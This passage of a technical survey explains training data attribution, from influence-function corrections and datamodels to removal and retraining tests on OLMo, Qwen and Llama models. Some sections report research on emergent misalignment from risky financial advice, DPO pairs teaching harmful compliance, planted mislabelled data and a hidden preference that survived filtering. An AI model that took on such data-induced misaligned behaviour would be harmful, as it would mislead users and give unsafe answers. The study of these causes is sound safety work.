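Koh and colleagues show that neither the high correlation nor the underestimation is guaranteed. For k copies of one point in a linear classifier, they derive a better estimate of the effect on a test prediction:

summed influence / (1 − kh)

where h is the leverage of a single copy. In the nine-copies example kh is 0.9, so the correction multiplies the sum by 10. The correction can differ greatly between groups. A group with a summed influence of 0.09 and a total leverage of 0.9 has a corrected effect of 0.9. Another with a summed influence of 0.18 and a total leverage of 0.1 has a corrected effect of 0.2, so the summed influences rank the two groups the wrong way round. Koh and colleagues built a small data set with this property, using repeated points along two perpendicular axes.

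Removing a group can also move the parameters in a different direction from the one the summed influences predict. Suppose that a training loss has curvature 10 along one parameter and 1 along another, and that a group contributes 9 and 0.1 of these curvatures. The group's gradients add up to (1, 1). The summed influences use the full curvatures and predict a shift of (0.1, 1). Removing the group leaves curvatures of 1 and 0.9, so the actual shift is about (1, 1.11). For a behaviour with gradient (1, −0.5), the predicted change is −0.4 and the actual change is about +0.44.

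Koh and colleagues deliberately searched for such reversals. They drew 120 random points with 60 features each, selected the pairs for which the corrected shift differed most in direction from the summed influences, and constructed a test point that made the two sets of estimates almost unrelated. So the counterexample proves that reversals can happen, but doesn't show how common they are.

The theory allowed a far wider spread than the experiments on real data showed, and the reason for this gap remained an open question. A stronger penalty on large parameters raised the correlations, as expected, because the penalty resists changes to the parameters equally whichever examples are removed. All of these models were convex, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks.

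### Updating the curvature

The most direct correction is to take the group's curvature out of the Hessian. The *one-step Newton estimate* does this in three steps:

1. Add up the gradients of the removed examples at the trained parameters.
2. Subtract the second derivatives of those examples from the Hessian H.
3. Multiply the summed gradient by the inverse of the reduced matrix.

In symbols, for a group S with total second derivatives H_S, the estimated shift is

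(H − H_S)⁻¹ · Σᵢ∈S ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ̂)

This estimate is exact if the training loss is quadratic, so it gives 0.9 for the nine copies. It captures redundancy among the removed examples because it accounts for the total curvature lost when they are removed together. It ignores any change in curvature as the parameters move.

That omission made little difference in Koh and colleagues' experiments. The Newton estimate was close to the actual effect on most of the data sets where they could feasibly compute it, though it was less accurate on the hospital data. Most of the error in the summed influences therefore came from keeping the removed examples' curvature in the Hessian.

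Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derive how the errors grow for logistic regression on random Gaussian data. If k of the n training examples are removed at random and the model has d parameters, the error in the Newton estimate of the parameters grows roughly as kd/n². When d is much larger than k, the influence function's error is greater by a factor of about √(d/k), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 400 parameters and 4 removed examples, this factor would be ten. The proof assumes that d and k are far below √n, but Rubinstein and Hopkins expect a similar pattern for larger groups and models.

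The Newton estimate requires a new Hessian inverse for every group, while influence functions reuse one, so it is impractical for searching through thousands of possible groups in a large model. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, instead calculate the Newton estimate for each example on its own and add up the results. In logistic regression and similar models, this only means dividing each example's influence by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is its leverage, so it takes hardly any extra computation.

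In tests with logistic regression on image, text and audio data, which removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, the rescaled estimates were close to the actual effects in almost every case, while ordinary influences were usually too small. The difference was largest when the model had many parameters relative to the number of examples, because single examples then have higher leverage. In another test, a mislabelled copy of a test image was added to the training set. The rescaled estimate was much closer than the ordinary influence to the actual effect of removing the copy, which is useful for detecting planted data.

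The rescaled estimate accounts for the curvature lost by removing each example alone, but not for the curvature lost by removing the rest of the group with it. Rubinstein and Hopkins's proof of its accuracy applies only when the examples in the group overlap little, and for the nine copies it covers groups of at most four. When all nine are removed, the estimate is 0.1, the same as the sum of nine exact leave-one-out effects.

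Another option is to continue the Taylor expansion. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a second-order term to the estimated change in the parameters, and report that for linear models the estimates correlate better with the results of retraining. For removing k of the nine copies, a second-order expansion gives 0.01k · (1 + 0.1k). The extra term accounts for the first part of the loss of resistance.

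| Copies removed | Summed influences | Rescaled influences | Second-order expansion | Newton estimate | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.144 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 9 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.171 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Adding more terms would eventually give the right answer here, but slowly. When all nine copies are removed, each term is 0.9 times the previous one, so it takes 22 terms to get within 10% of the actual shift.

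### Interactions in the behaviour itself

Examples can also interact through the behaviour that someone measures. Even if two removals shift the parameters independently, the two shifts together may raise a curved test loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for this. If dᵢ is the estimated parameter shift from removing example i, and F is the matrix of second derivatives of the behaviour f, their estimate for a group is

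Σᵢ ∇fᵀdᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢᵀ F dⱼ

The first sum is the usual linear estimate. The second has one term for every pair of examples in the group, including each example paired with itself. For a loss that curves upwards, a pair's term is positive when the two removals push the model in similar directions.

In logistic regression, two similar examples usually have a positive interaction if they share a label and a negative one if they don't. This matches a familiar principle for choosing training data. A second picture of a 4 that resembles the first adds little, but a 4 and a 9 that look alike help locate the boundary between the classes.

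Heo and colleagues removed groups of similar examples and compared the estimates with retraining from scratch. They tested six combinations of data set and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9 image classifier. Their estimate had the highest rank correlation with the retraining results in all six, exceeding that of summed influences by up to 0.67. Basu and colleagues' second-order term gave unstable results, and adding it to the new estimate either made almost no difference or lowered the correlation substantially. Heo and colleagues attribute this to neural networks having many minima, which means the retrained parameters need not change smoothly as the weights of the examples change.

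The pairwise term doesn't solve the problem of the nine copies, because it still uses first-order parameter shifts. If the behaviour is θ itself, which has no curvature, the estimate stays at 0.09. If the behaviour is the loss on an identical test point, the interaction term raises the linear estimate from 0.009 to 0.013, while the actual increase is 0.495. Using the Newton shift of 0.9 in the same second-order formula gives exactly 0.495. Most of the error in this example comes from ignoring the lost resistance, though the large gains in Heo and colleagues' tests suggest that the curvature of the test loss matters a good deal in practice.

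Even an incomplete interaction term can help someone choose data. When Heo and colleagues picked training images with the highest individual influences from a pool of 5,000, small selections contained only a few of the ten classes, and the retrained networks did worse than with randomly chosen images. With the interaction term, the selections were about as varied as random ones and gave a lower test loss. (In a similar test with fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, average scores were 66.9 with the term, 57.3 without it and 63.0 for random selection.)

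### Sharing credit along a path or across subsets

All of these corrections use derivatives at the intact model. Other methods also use models trained on different data.

Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, adapt integrated gradients to training data. Their path keeps every training input and gradually changes the labels from those in a *baseline data set* to the real ones. The baseline labels come from a version of the model that has partly unlearned the test example. At several points on the path, the method briefly updates the model and calculates how each label's change affects the test loss. An example's score is the sum of these effects, and all the scores add up to the difference in test loss between the two ends of the path.

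For the nine copies, suppose that the baseline labels are all 0 instead of 1. The trained θ is then 0 at the baseline end of the path and 0.9 at the other, and each copy receives a score of 0.1. The nine scores add up to the effect of removing all nine copies, but they don't show that the copies are redundant. Removing a single copy shifts θ by only 0.0111, a ninth of its score. The relabelled copies also keep all of their curvature along the whole path, so the method never measures how curvature falls when examples are removed.

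On 5,000 handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues report an LDS of 0.16, which is low but higher than the 0.10 for influence functions and 0.14 for TracIn. In linear regression with little noise in the training labels, their method and influence functions scored almost the same, at 0.859 and 0.856. When the training labels were noisy and the test labels nearly noise-free, their method scored 0.768 and influence functions scored 0.423. Their method therefore seems to help most when the training labels are unreliable.

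Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, applies Shapley values to training examples. Each of the nine copies again gets 0.1, because the copies are interchangeable and their values must add up to 0.9. Adding the values of five copies gives a predicted shift of 0.5 for removing them, five times the actual shift. Data Shapley accounts for redundancy when it assigns the values, but a sum of fixed values can't reflect that removing the first copy has much less effect than removing the last.

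Direct computation of Data Shapley requires training on many subsets of the data. An in-run version avoids this by treating each training step as a separate game among the examples in its batch. It approximates the change in test loss during that step and adds up each example's share over the run. With a first-order approximation, the shares are the same gradient dot products that TracIn uses. A second-order version includes interactions between examples in the same batch, but not between copies of an example that appear in different batches. Like TracIn, both versions leave out how removing an example would have changed later steps.

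### Fitting a model to the results of retraining

A *datamodel* is a small statistical model that predicts the result of training from the list of included examples. To build one, researchers train on many random subsets, record the behaviour each time, and fit a formula to the results. Ilyas and others introduced the linear version in 2022:

v̂(z) = c + Σⱼ bⱼzⱼ

where zⱼ is 1 if example or group j was in the training set and 0 if it was not. Each measured result includes everything that refitting did in response. The formula can only average these reactions, though, because bⱼ is the same whatever else is in the training set.

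Suppose that two web pages give the library's closing time and the chatbot answers correctly if its training data included at least one of them. If each random subset includes each page half the time, independently of the other, a linear datamodel gives both pages a coefficient of 0.5. If each page is included 90% of the time, the coefficients fall to 0.1, because removing one page changes the answer only when the other is also absent, which happens 10% of the time. The datamodel then predicts that removing both pages lowers the score by 0.2, but the score actually falls from 1 (correct) to 0 (incorrect).

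Random test subsets rarely expose this error, because a random half of the data omits all nine copies of a point only about once in 500 draws. A method with fixed scores can therefore have a high LDS and still fail badly when someone removes every copy on purpose.

Retraining a language model on each of hundreds of subsets takes too much computation. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) imitates the retrained models with less computation. For each random subset, it learns a small adjustment that turns the original model's activations into a change in its logits. It trains each adjustment to improve the model's predictions on the subset's text without changing its predictions on other text. To attribute an answer, STRIDE applies each adjustment, records how the loss changes, and looks for a short list of training examples whose scores would explain the changes.

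STRIDE had an LDS of 0.16 to 0.18 on four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The strongest alternative, AirRep, reached 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models. On the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours, while Dagli and colleagues estimate that AirRep would have taken 116 hours. For fine-tuned models, STRIDE scored best on two data sets and AirRep on the other two.

STRIDE can't represent redundancy between training examples because it assumes that their effects add up. Part of its training objective even pushes the simulated responses towards additivity before it computes any scores. Dagli and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when memorisation is strongly nonlinear. They also describe the adjustments as fitted to the results of actual retraining, but the training objective uses only the frozen model and the text. The simulation therefore includes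 compensation only to the extent that a small adjustment to the logits happens to imitate it.

A datamodel needs terms for combinations of examples if it is to represent redundancy. For the two web pages, the exact formula is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂. With more sources, the number of possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable. If any one of ten sources is enough, the full formula has 1,023 terms. But the same function can also be written compactly:

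1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) ⋯ (1 − z₁₀)

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, fit formulas of this kind. The simpler of their two versions is a sum of a few products, in which each factor depends on whether one group of data is present. With 24 groups, two such products need 96 numbers, while a table of every possible subset would have almost 17 million entries. The formula can represent redundancy and sources that are useful only in combination. Because it is fitted to retrained models, its predictions include the effects of refitting.

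To test it, Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers on different subsets of 24 groups of data. Each question required combining three relations, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Several groups taught the same relation. Both versions made better predictions for unseen subsets after 512 training runs than linear, polynomial and kernel datamodels did after 1,024. The more elaborate version's normalised squared error was 89% lower than the linear datamodel's.

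Heidari and colleagues had designed that task to contain strong interactions. The share of variance explained rose from 0.579 to 0.668 on a more ordinary task, fine-tuning a model on factual associations. This smaller gain suggests that the additive part accounts for most of what is predictable there. The method also takes hundreds of training runs, and a researcher has to choose the groups before the first one.

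## Removal and retraining tests in language models

The LDS measures how well scores predict the effects of random removals. A developer who wants to get rid of a behaviour would instead remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain. If the scores identify the right examples, this should weaken the behaviour more than removing the same number at random.

### Filtering a general fine-tuning set

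In the 2026 post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee ran a removal and retraining test on OLMo 3 7B, a language model with public training data. They started from the checkpoint before *fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations to act as an assistant. To save computation, they fine-tuned it on a 1% sample of the full set (25,000 examples) and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed.

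They chose seven behaviours in which the fine-tuned model differed from the starting checkpoint. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal on political questions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They scored every training example for each behaviour in four ways:

- **Probe:** a logistic regression learns to separate the activations of responses that show the behaviour from those of responses that don't. It then scores the activations of each training example.
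- **Activation score:** this compares how fine-tuning shifted the activations on a training example with how it shifted them on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- **LLM judge:** another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each example and rates from −5 to 5 how much it might encourage the behaviour.
- **EK-FAC:** this is an influence function with the EK-FAC approximation to the curvature.

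Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples by each score and fine-tuned again from the same checkpoint. They repeated this with the top 25% in a second round. Each new model answered 100 questions per behaviour. As a control, Rosser and Lee removed equal numbers of random examples.

Targeted removal generally reduced behaviours no more than random removal did, except for refusal. Removal using a probe for references to ethical frameworks also seemed to work, but that model scored like the starting checkpoint on every other behaviour too, so the fine-tuning had probably gone badly. Surprisingly, removing 2,500 examples chosen for "your feelings are valid" didn't make the model say it any less, even though only about 0.2% of the examples, or some 50 conversations, contain such wording. Stripping the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

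The scores did better in a test with a known cause. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning on narrowly bad data, such as reckless financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, removed the 6,000 examples with the highest scores, and retrained:

| Removal based on | Finance examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
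|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation score | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the finance examples than the activation score did, but left twice as much misalignment. Either some finance examples matter much more than others, or chance differences between training runs are large. Each model gave 800 answers, so EK-FAC's 1.8-point lead over random removal is only about one standard error, without counting any variation between runs.

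This control was also much easier than the main experiment, because half of the training set had the same recognisable fault and the number of examples removed equalled the number of faulty ones.

One commenter on the post called its title mildly misleading, and a member of the project agreed that the results don't apply to filtering data for pretraining, the first stage of training. Another commenter tried a quick replication with an AI model's help and found that removing bold markers from the right examples did reduce bold text. This commenter believed the original test had changed only the coding examples, although the post describes stripping the markers from the training data in general. In the replication, 69% of answers contained bold text before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original. The commenter warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways, so the bold-text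 result is best treated as unsettled.

A third commenter suggested that filtering fails because the features that evoke a whole persona are spread through the text in ways no reader could recognise. The commenter compared this with an earlier experiment, in which a hidden preference remained after researchers removed every example that seemed likely to cause it. A project member found the suggestion reasonable for the fine-tuning results, but suspected that the earlier experiment involved subtle differences in meaning that an expert could spot.

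### Derivatives and measures of resemblance

EK-FAC is the only linear estimate among Rosser and Lee's four scores. The probe and activation scores measure whether an example resembles the behaviour in the network's internal activations, and the judge's rating depends only on the text. These three scores don't predict how much the behaviour would change without the example.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how a series of simplifications leads from one kind of score to the other. They represent a trait such as "evil" by a direction v in the model's activations, so the behaviour is v · a, the activation a along that direction. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, and J the derivative of the activations with respect to the parameters. Leaving out signs, the steps are:

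1. Start with the influence function for v · a, which they call *Concept Influence*.
2. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which gives vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ g.
3. Replace J_test J_trainᵀ with the identity matrix too, which leaves v · g.
4. Replace g with the difference between the activations on the training response and those on the model's own response to the same prompt. This score is the *projection difference*.
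5. Leave out the model's own response. The result is the *vector filter*, v · a on the training example.

Step 2 drops the refitting, and step 3 assumes that training on one text moves the activations on every other text in the same way. After step 5, a response can score high because the model would already have written something like it, even though training on it would then change little. So although the vector filter is formally a first-order approximation, in practice it measures resemblance.

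The vector filter is also much faster. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference and 1,170 for Concept Influence, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

### Mislabelled preference pairs in OLMo 2

Removal worked much better in a study of OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the same family. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) examined the model's training by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Each DPO training example is a pair of responses to one prompt, and training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The checkpoint before DPO almost never did.

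Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 pairs by three scores. The first is the cosine similarity between a *probing vector* and the difference in activations between a pair's accepted and rejected responses. The probing vector is the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless responses to 150 prompts. The second score, LESS, compares gradients after adjusting them for the Adam optimizer, so it is a linear sensitivity that does not account for refitting. For the third, an LLM judge rated how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one.

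They then either removed the highest-scoring pairs or switched their labels, so that the rejected response became the accepted one, and repeated the DPO training. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to 120 test prompts, with 100 responses per prompt. With the original data, 7.6% of responses were harmful.

| Score | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
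|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| LESS | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Probing vector | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| LLM judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by the probing vector, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63%. Switching the labels on these pairs cut harmful responses by 78%. Many of the top pairs were plain labelling errors, in which the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

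Switching 30,000 random pairs cut the harmful responses by 35%, so only part of the 78% reduction came from choosing the right pairs. Random switching probably weakens everything the model learns from DPO, including this behaviour. It also lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to 68.5%, about as much as targeted switching did, while removing pairs caused no such drop.

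The switching results also show how poorly a linear estimate can extrapolate. At the start of DPO training, swapping the two responses exactly reverses a pair's gradient, which is equivalent to changing the pair's weight from 1 to −1. Removal changes the weight only to 0, so to first order switching should have twice the effect. With 3,000 pairs, switching had at most half the effect of removal for all three scores. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise in the data, but this doesn't explain why switching did worse than removal.

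Removing the first 12,000 pairs by LESS score worked well, but removing another 18,000 brought much of the behaviour back. Xiao and Aranguri think gradient scores measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for pairs less similar to the test prompts. The larger removal may also have taken out pairs that taught the model to refuse. Xiao and Aranguri tested only one behaviour, and their confidence intervals reflect the choice of prompts, not differences between training runs.

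The largest reduction, 85%, came from removing every pair that contained a response from any of four language models. These four had supplied a disproportionate share of the top-ranked accepted responses. But this removed at least 92,000 pairs, about a quarter of the data, and there is no reported comparison with removing four source models chosen at random.

Rosser and Lee's failures are compatible with this success, because the harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 was a failure to refuse, and refusal was the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter. Both behaviours seem to depend on a limited set of examples that directly show a model complying or refusing.

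### Removal tests and sufficiency tests

In a *sufficiency test*, researchers train a model on only the highest-scoring examples and check whether the behaviour appears. Kowal and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the models on four data sets. Half of each data set was harmless, and the other half was misaligned, consisting of bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mathematics solutions with mistakes. An LLM judge rated the models' answers from 0 to 100 for traits such as "evil".

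Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait scores, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. The simpler vector methods were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, which have little to do with evil.

Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, a model trained on the full mixture had an evil score of about 1, while one trained on the selected subset scored roughly ten times as high.

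A set of examples can pass a sufficiency test even if removing it has no effect. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 conversations encourage a behaviour, that any 300 of them produce it at full strength, and that fewer than 300 produce it in proportion to their number. Suppose also that a good attribution score ranks 1,000 of the 2,000 highest. Training on only those 1,000 would produce the behaviour at full strength, but so would training on the other 9,000 conversations, because they include the remaining 1,000 that encourage it.

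| Training set | Encouraging conversations | Strength of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2,000 | 100% |
| Without the top 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Without a random 1,000 | about 1,800 | 100% |
| Only the top 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Only a random 1,000 | about 200 | 67% |

This score looks no better than chance in the removal test because the remaining 1,000 conversations are more than enough to teach the behaviour. The sufficiency test shows that the score does identify relevant examples. A researcher would have to remove more than 1,700 of the 2,000 conversations for the removal test to show this.

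The insecure-code subset had a stronger effect than the full set that contained it, which redundancy can't explain. The remaining data must have suppressed the trait, presumably because the harmless examples taught the model to behave normally. A sufficiency test removes this suppression along with the other examples. Shapley values average a group's contribution over every order in which the groups could be added. A sufficiency test measures that contribution when the group is added first, and a removal test measures it when the group is added last.

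Examples can pass a sufficiency test without having caused the behaviour in the original model. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on coding problems alone, the model still developed a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides. The coding problems were sufficient for these behaviours, but so was almost any other part of the data. A fair control is therefore a random subset of the same size.

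The result was clearer for refusal. Training on coding problems alone didn't increase refusal, but it returned when Rosser and Lee added back the top 25% of examples as ranked by the judge or the probe. Removing the chosen examples had also reduced refusal, and the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

Kowal and colleagues also tested selection on OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. If 5% of the data is enough for the full gain in instruction-following, removing a different 5% should hardly affect that gain.

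### Deleting, doubling and rewriting the same examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, kept the choice of examples fixed and varied what they did with them. They studied *abstention*, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters: OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B. For each model, they used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage abstention and the 2.5% that should most discourage it.

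They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, after making one of three changes to a selected group:

- Deleting the examples.
- Doubling their weight in the loss.
- Keeping the prompts but replacing the responses, either with statements that the model can't answer or with attempts to answer.

Several random groups of the same size served as controls. The outcome measured throughout training was the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

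Deleting and doubling training examples, the two changes whose effects an influence function is supposed to predict, gave unstable results, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Trying other weights didn't produce a consistent relationship between the weight and how much the model abstained.

Rewriting the responses had much larger and more lasting effects. Rewriting them as abstentions increased abstention, and rewriting them as attempted answers reduced it. Both rewrites worked better on the selected examples than on random ones. Rewriting the supposedly encouraging examples often caused a large early shift that faded. For the supposedly discouraging examples, the effect tended to grow later in training, though not in every model. Luo and colleagues report a similar contrast between reweighting and rewriting for refusals of unsafe requests.

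The influence scores thus contained some useful information, since random prompts did worse. But Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting a response is a different kind of change from the one influence functions estimate, because the new response has a new gradient. The selected prompts may simply resemble the test questions. One example that supposedly encouraged the behaviour asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and teaching a model to abstain on such prompts would naturally carry over to other unanswerable questions. The scores can therefore identify good places to add new training signals even if the original responses had little effect.

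### Checking scores against known sources

Another approach starts with the data that should matter, confirms their effect by removing them, and checks whether attribution scores find them. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with GPT-2-type models trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences containing the pattern. They tested whether each model preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones.

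At the largest size, removing sentences with words such as "anymore" in negative contexts lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54% (guessing gives 50%). Removal also had a large effect on most of the other patterns.

Facts were harder to remove. The model trained on Wikipedia correctly answered 20.5% of 3,221 questions about facts such as the capital of Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact the model had learned, along with sentences that mentioned just one part if it was fairly rare, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell only to 17.3%. Of the roughly 660 facts the first model had learned, the retrained model got 261 wrong but still got about 400 right without those sentences. It also got about 160 facts right that the first model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing wrong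 answers, but they trained only one model per condition, so chance may also play a part.

They tested the scores only on questions where removal had changed whether the model answered correctly. To isolate the relevant property, they ranked training sentences by how much more each supported the correct answer than an incorrect one. For the largest grammar model, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern in the best case, but only 30% did in the worst case, which concerned words such as "himself". Simple keyword search reached 100% there. For facts learned from Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact.

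Many of the other high-scoring sentences contained related evidence, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a question about "the boy hurt himself", so they weren't necessarily errors. Such sentences could help a model compensate when the direct evidence is missing. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't remove them, so their effect is unknown.

Redundancy can make gradient scores miss the right documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts that it could have learned only from the documents they supplied. They measured what share of a fact's N documents appeared in the top N of each method's ranking. As N rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC.

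Part of the reason is that the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p = 0.99, the gradient on the token that states the fact is a fiftieth of what it would be at p = 0.5, other things being equal. The score for the whole document then comes mostly from less predictable words that have nothing to do with the fact.

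Yu and colleagues instead used −log(p / (1 − p)), which removes this factor, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the share recovered by a plain gradient dot product rose from 0.01 to 1.00. On a separate benchmark, changing the loss also increased the effect of removing the selected documents and retraining, by up to 4.9 times.

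The new score finds sources better, but it is no longer the derivative with respect to an example's weight in the actual training loss. A low score under the original loss may be partly right, since removing one of 50 documents that state the same fact should have little effect, but someone who wants to erase the fact needs to find all 50.

### Diagnosing a failed removal

When targeted removal does no better than the random control, other data may have compensated, the score may have picked the wrong examples, or noise may be hiding a real effect. Several experiments can help to separate these explanations, as long as each includes random examples as a control:

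| Experiment | Other data compensate | The score picked the wrong examples | Noise hides the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with several seeds | The effect stays close to zero | The effect stays the same as for random removal | A consistent difference from random removal emerges |
| Remove growing amounts | Little change at first, then a sharp fall, sooner than with random removal | The same curve as for random removal | Larger removals stand out from the noise |
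| Train only on the selected examples | Stronger behaviour than with a random subset | No stronger than with a random subset | Stronger on average over many seeds |
| Replace the responses with opposite ones | A larger change than with random replacements | No larger than with random replacements | A larger effect that is easier to detect |

Random removals give a rough idea of the noise. In Xiao and Aranguri's study, the three random removals left 6.8%, 8.2% and 6.7% harmful responses, a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, though the removals differed in size, so this may not be pure noise. If single runs vary by that much, it would take eight runs of the removal being tested and eight of random removal to measure the difference between them with a standard error of 0.4 points. The 63% reduction is far too large to be noise of this size, but a reduction of one point could easily go unnoticed.

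Repeating all of training takes a lot of compute. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for changing particular batches of data and retraining from saved checkpoints. This avoids repeating the earlier steps and keeps their random variation out of the comparison.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, poor selection can't fully explain why the deletions failed, because rewriting the same examples worked better than rewriting random ones. Noise also seems unlikely to explain all of the failures, since the data order was fixed and the problem appeared in four models. Compensation is plausible, but a poor estimate of the size or sign of each example's effect would also fit the results.

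The OLMo 3 result is harder to interpret. Rosser and Lee used the judge's scores to remove increasing amounts of data for one behaviour, presenting both sides. This never worked better than random removal, and the two curves fell together. According to the table, this suggests that the judge picked the wrong examples. But the curves would also coincide if every example contributed about equally, because no ranking could then do better than chance. The training runs on coding problems alone support this second explanation, since a narrow and seemingly unrelated part of the data produced the same behaviour.

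Some of the compensation may have come from data used before fine-tuning, which Rosser and Lee did not remove. Their starting checkpoint had already trained on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, including material related to the fine-tuning set. When they started the checkpoint's reasoning with "Okay", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours the gap disappeared. Refusal didn't increase at all, which is consistent with refusal being easier to filter.

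They therefore repeated the removals for two behaviours, starting from a checkpoint that hadn't seen those 100 billion tokens. Removal was somewhat more effective this time, especially for the behaviour of telling users that their feelings are valid, but still less effective than they had expected.

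## Attributing an answer to parts of the prompt

When researchers remove a passage from a prompt, they run the same model on the shorter prompt, so random differences between training runs don't add noise to the measured effect.

The behaviour is usually the log-probability of the model's original answer. Researchers place this same answer after each altered prompt and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The result shows how much less likely the answer has become, but not what the model would have written instead.

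*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *contributive* attribution, which looks for passages that caused an answer, from *corroborative* attribution, which looks for passages that support it. Removing a passage measures its contribution. If the chatbot misreads "opens at six" as a closing time, that passage caused the answer even though no passage supports it.

### Gradients with respect to the prompt

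Each token enters the network as a list of numbers called its *embedding*. One backward pass gives the derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to every number in every embedding. There are two common ways to turn these derivatives into a score for a passage:

- **Gradient norm:** the overall size of the derivatives for the passage's tokens.
- **Gradient × input:** each derivative times the matching number in the embedding, added up over the passage.

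Setting the embeddings to zero, the change that gradient × input estimates, differs from deleting the passage, which also moves the later tokens forward.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) shows that, to first order, the gradient norm times the size of a small change in the embeddings is an upper limit on the change in log-probability. The norm doesn't estimate the effect of removing a passage, and because it is never negative, it can't distinguish a passage that supports the answer from one that works against it.

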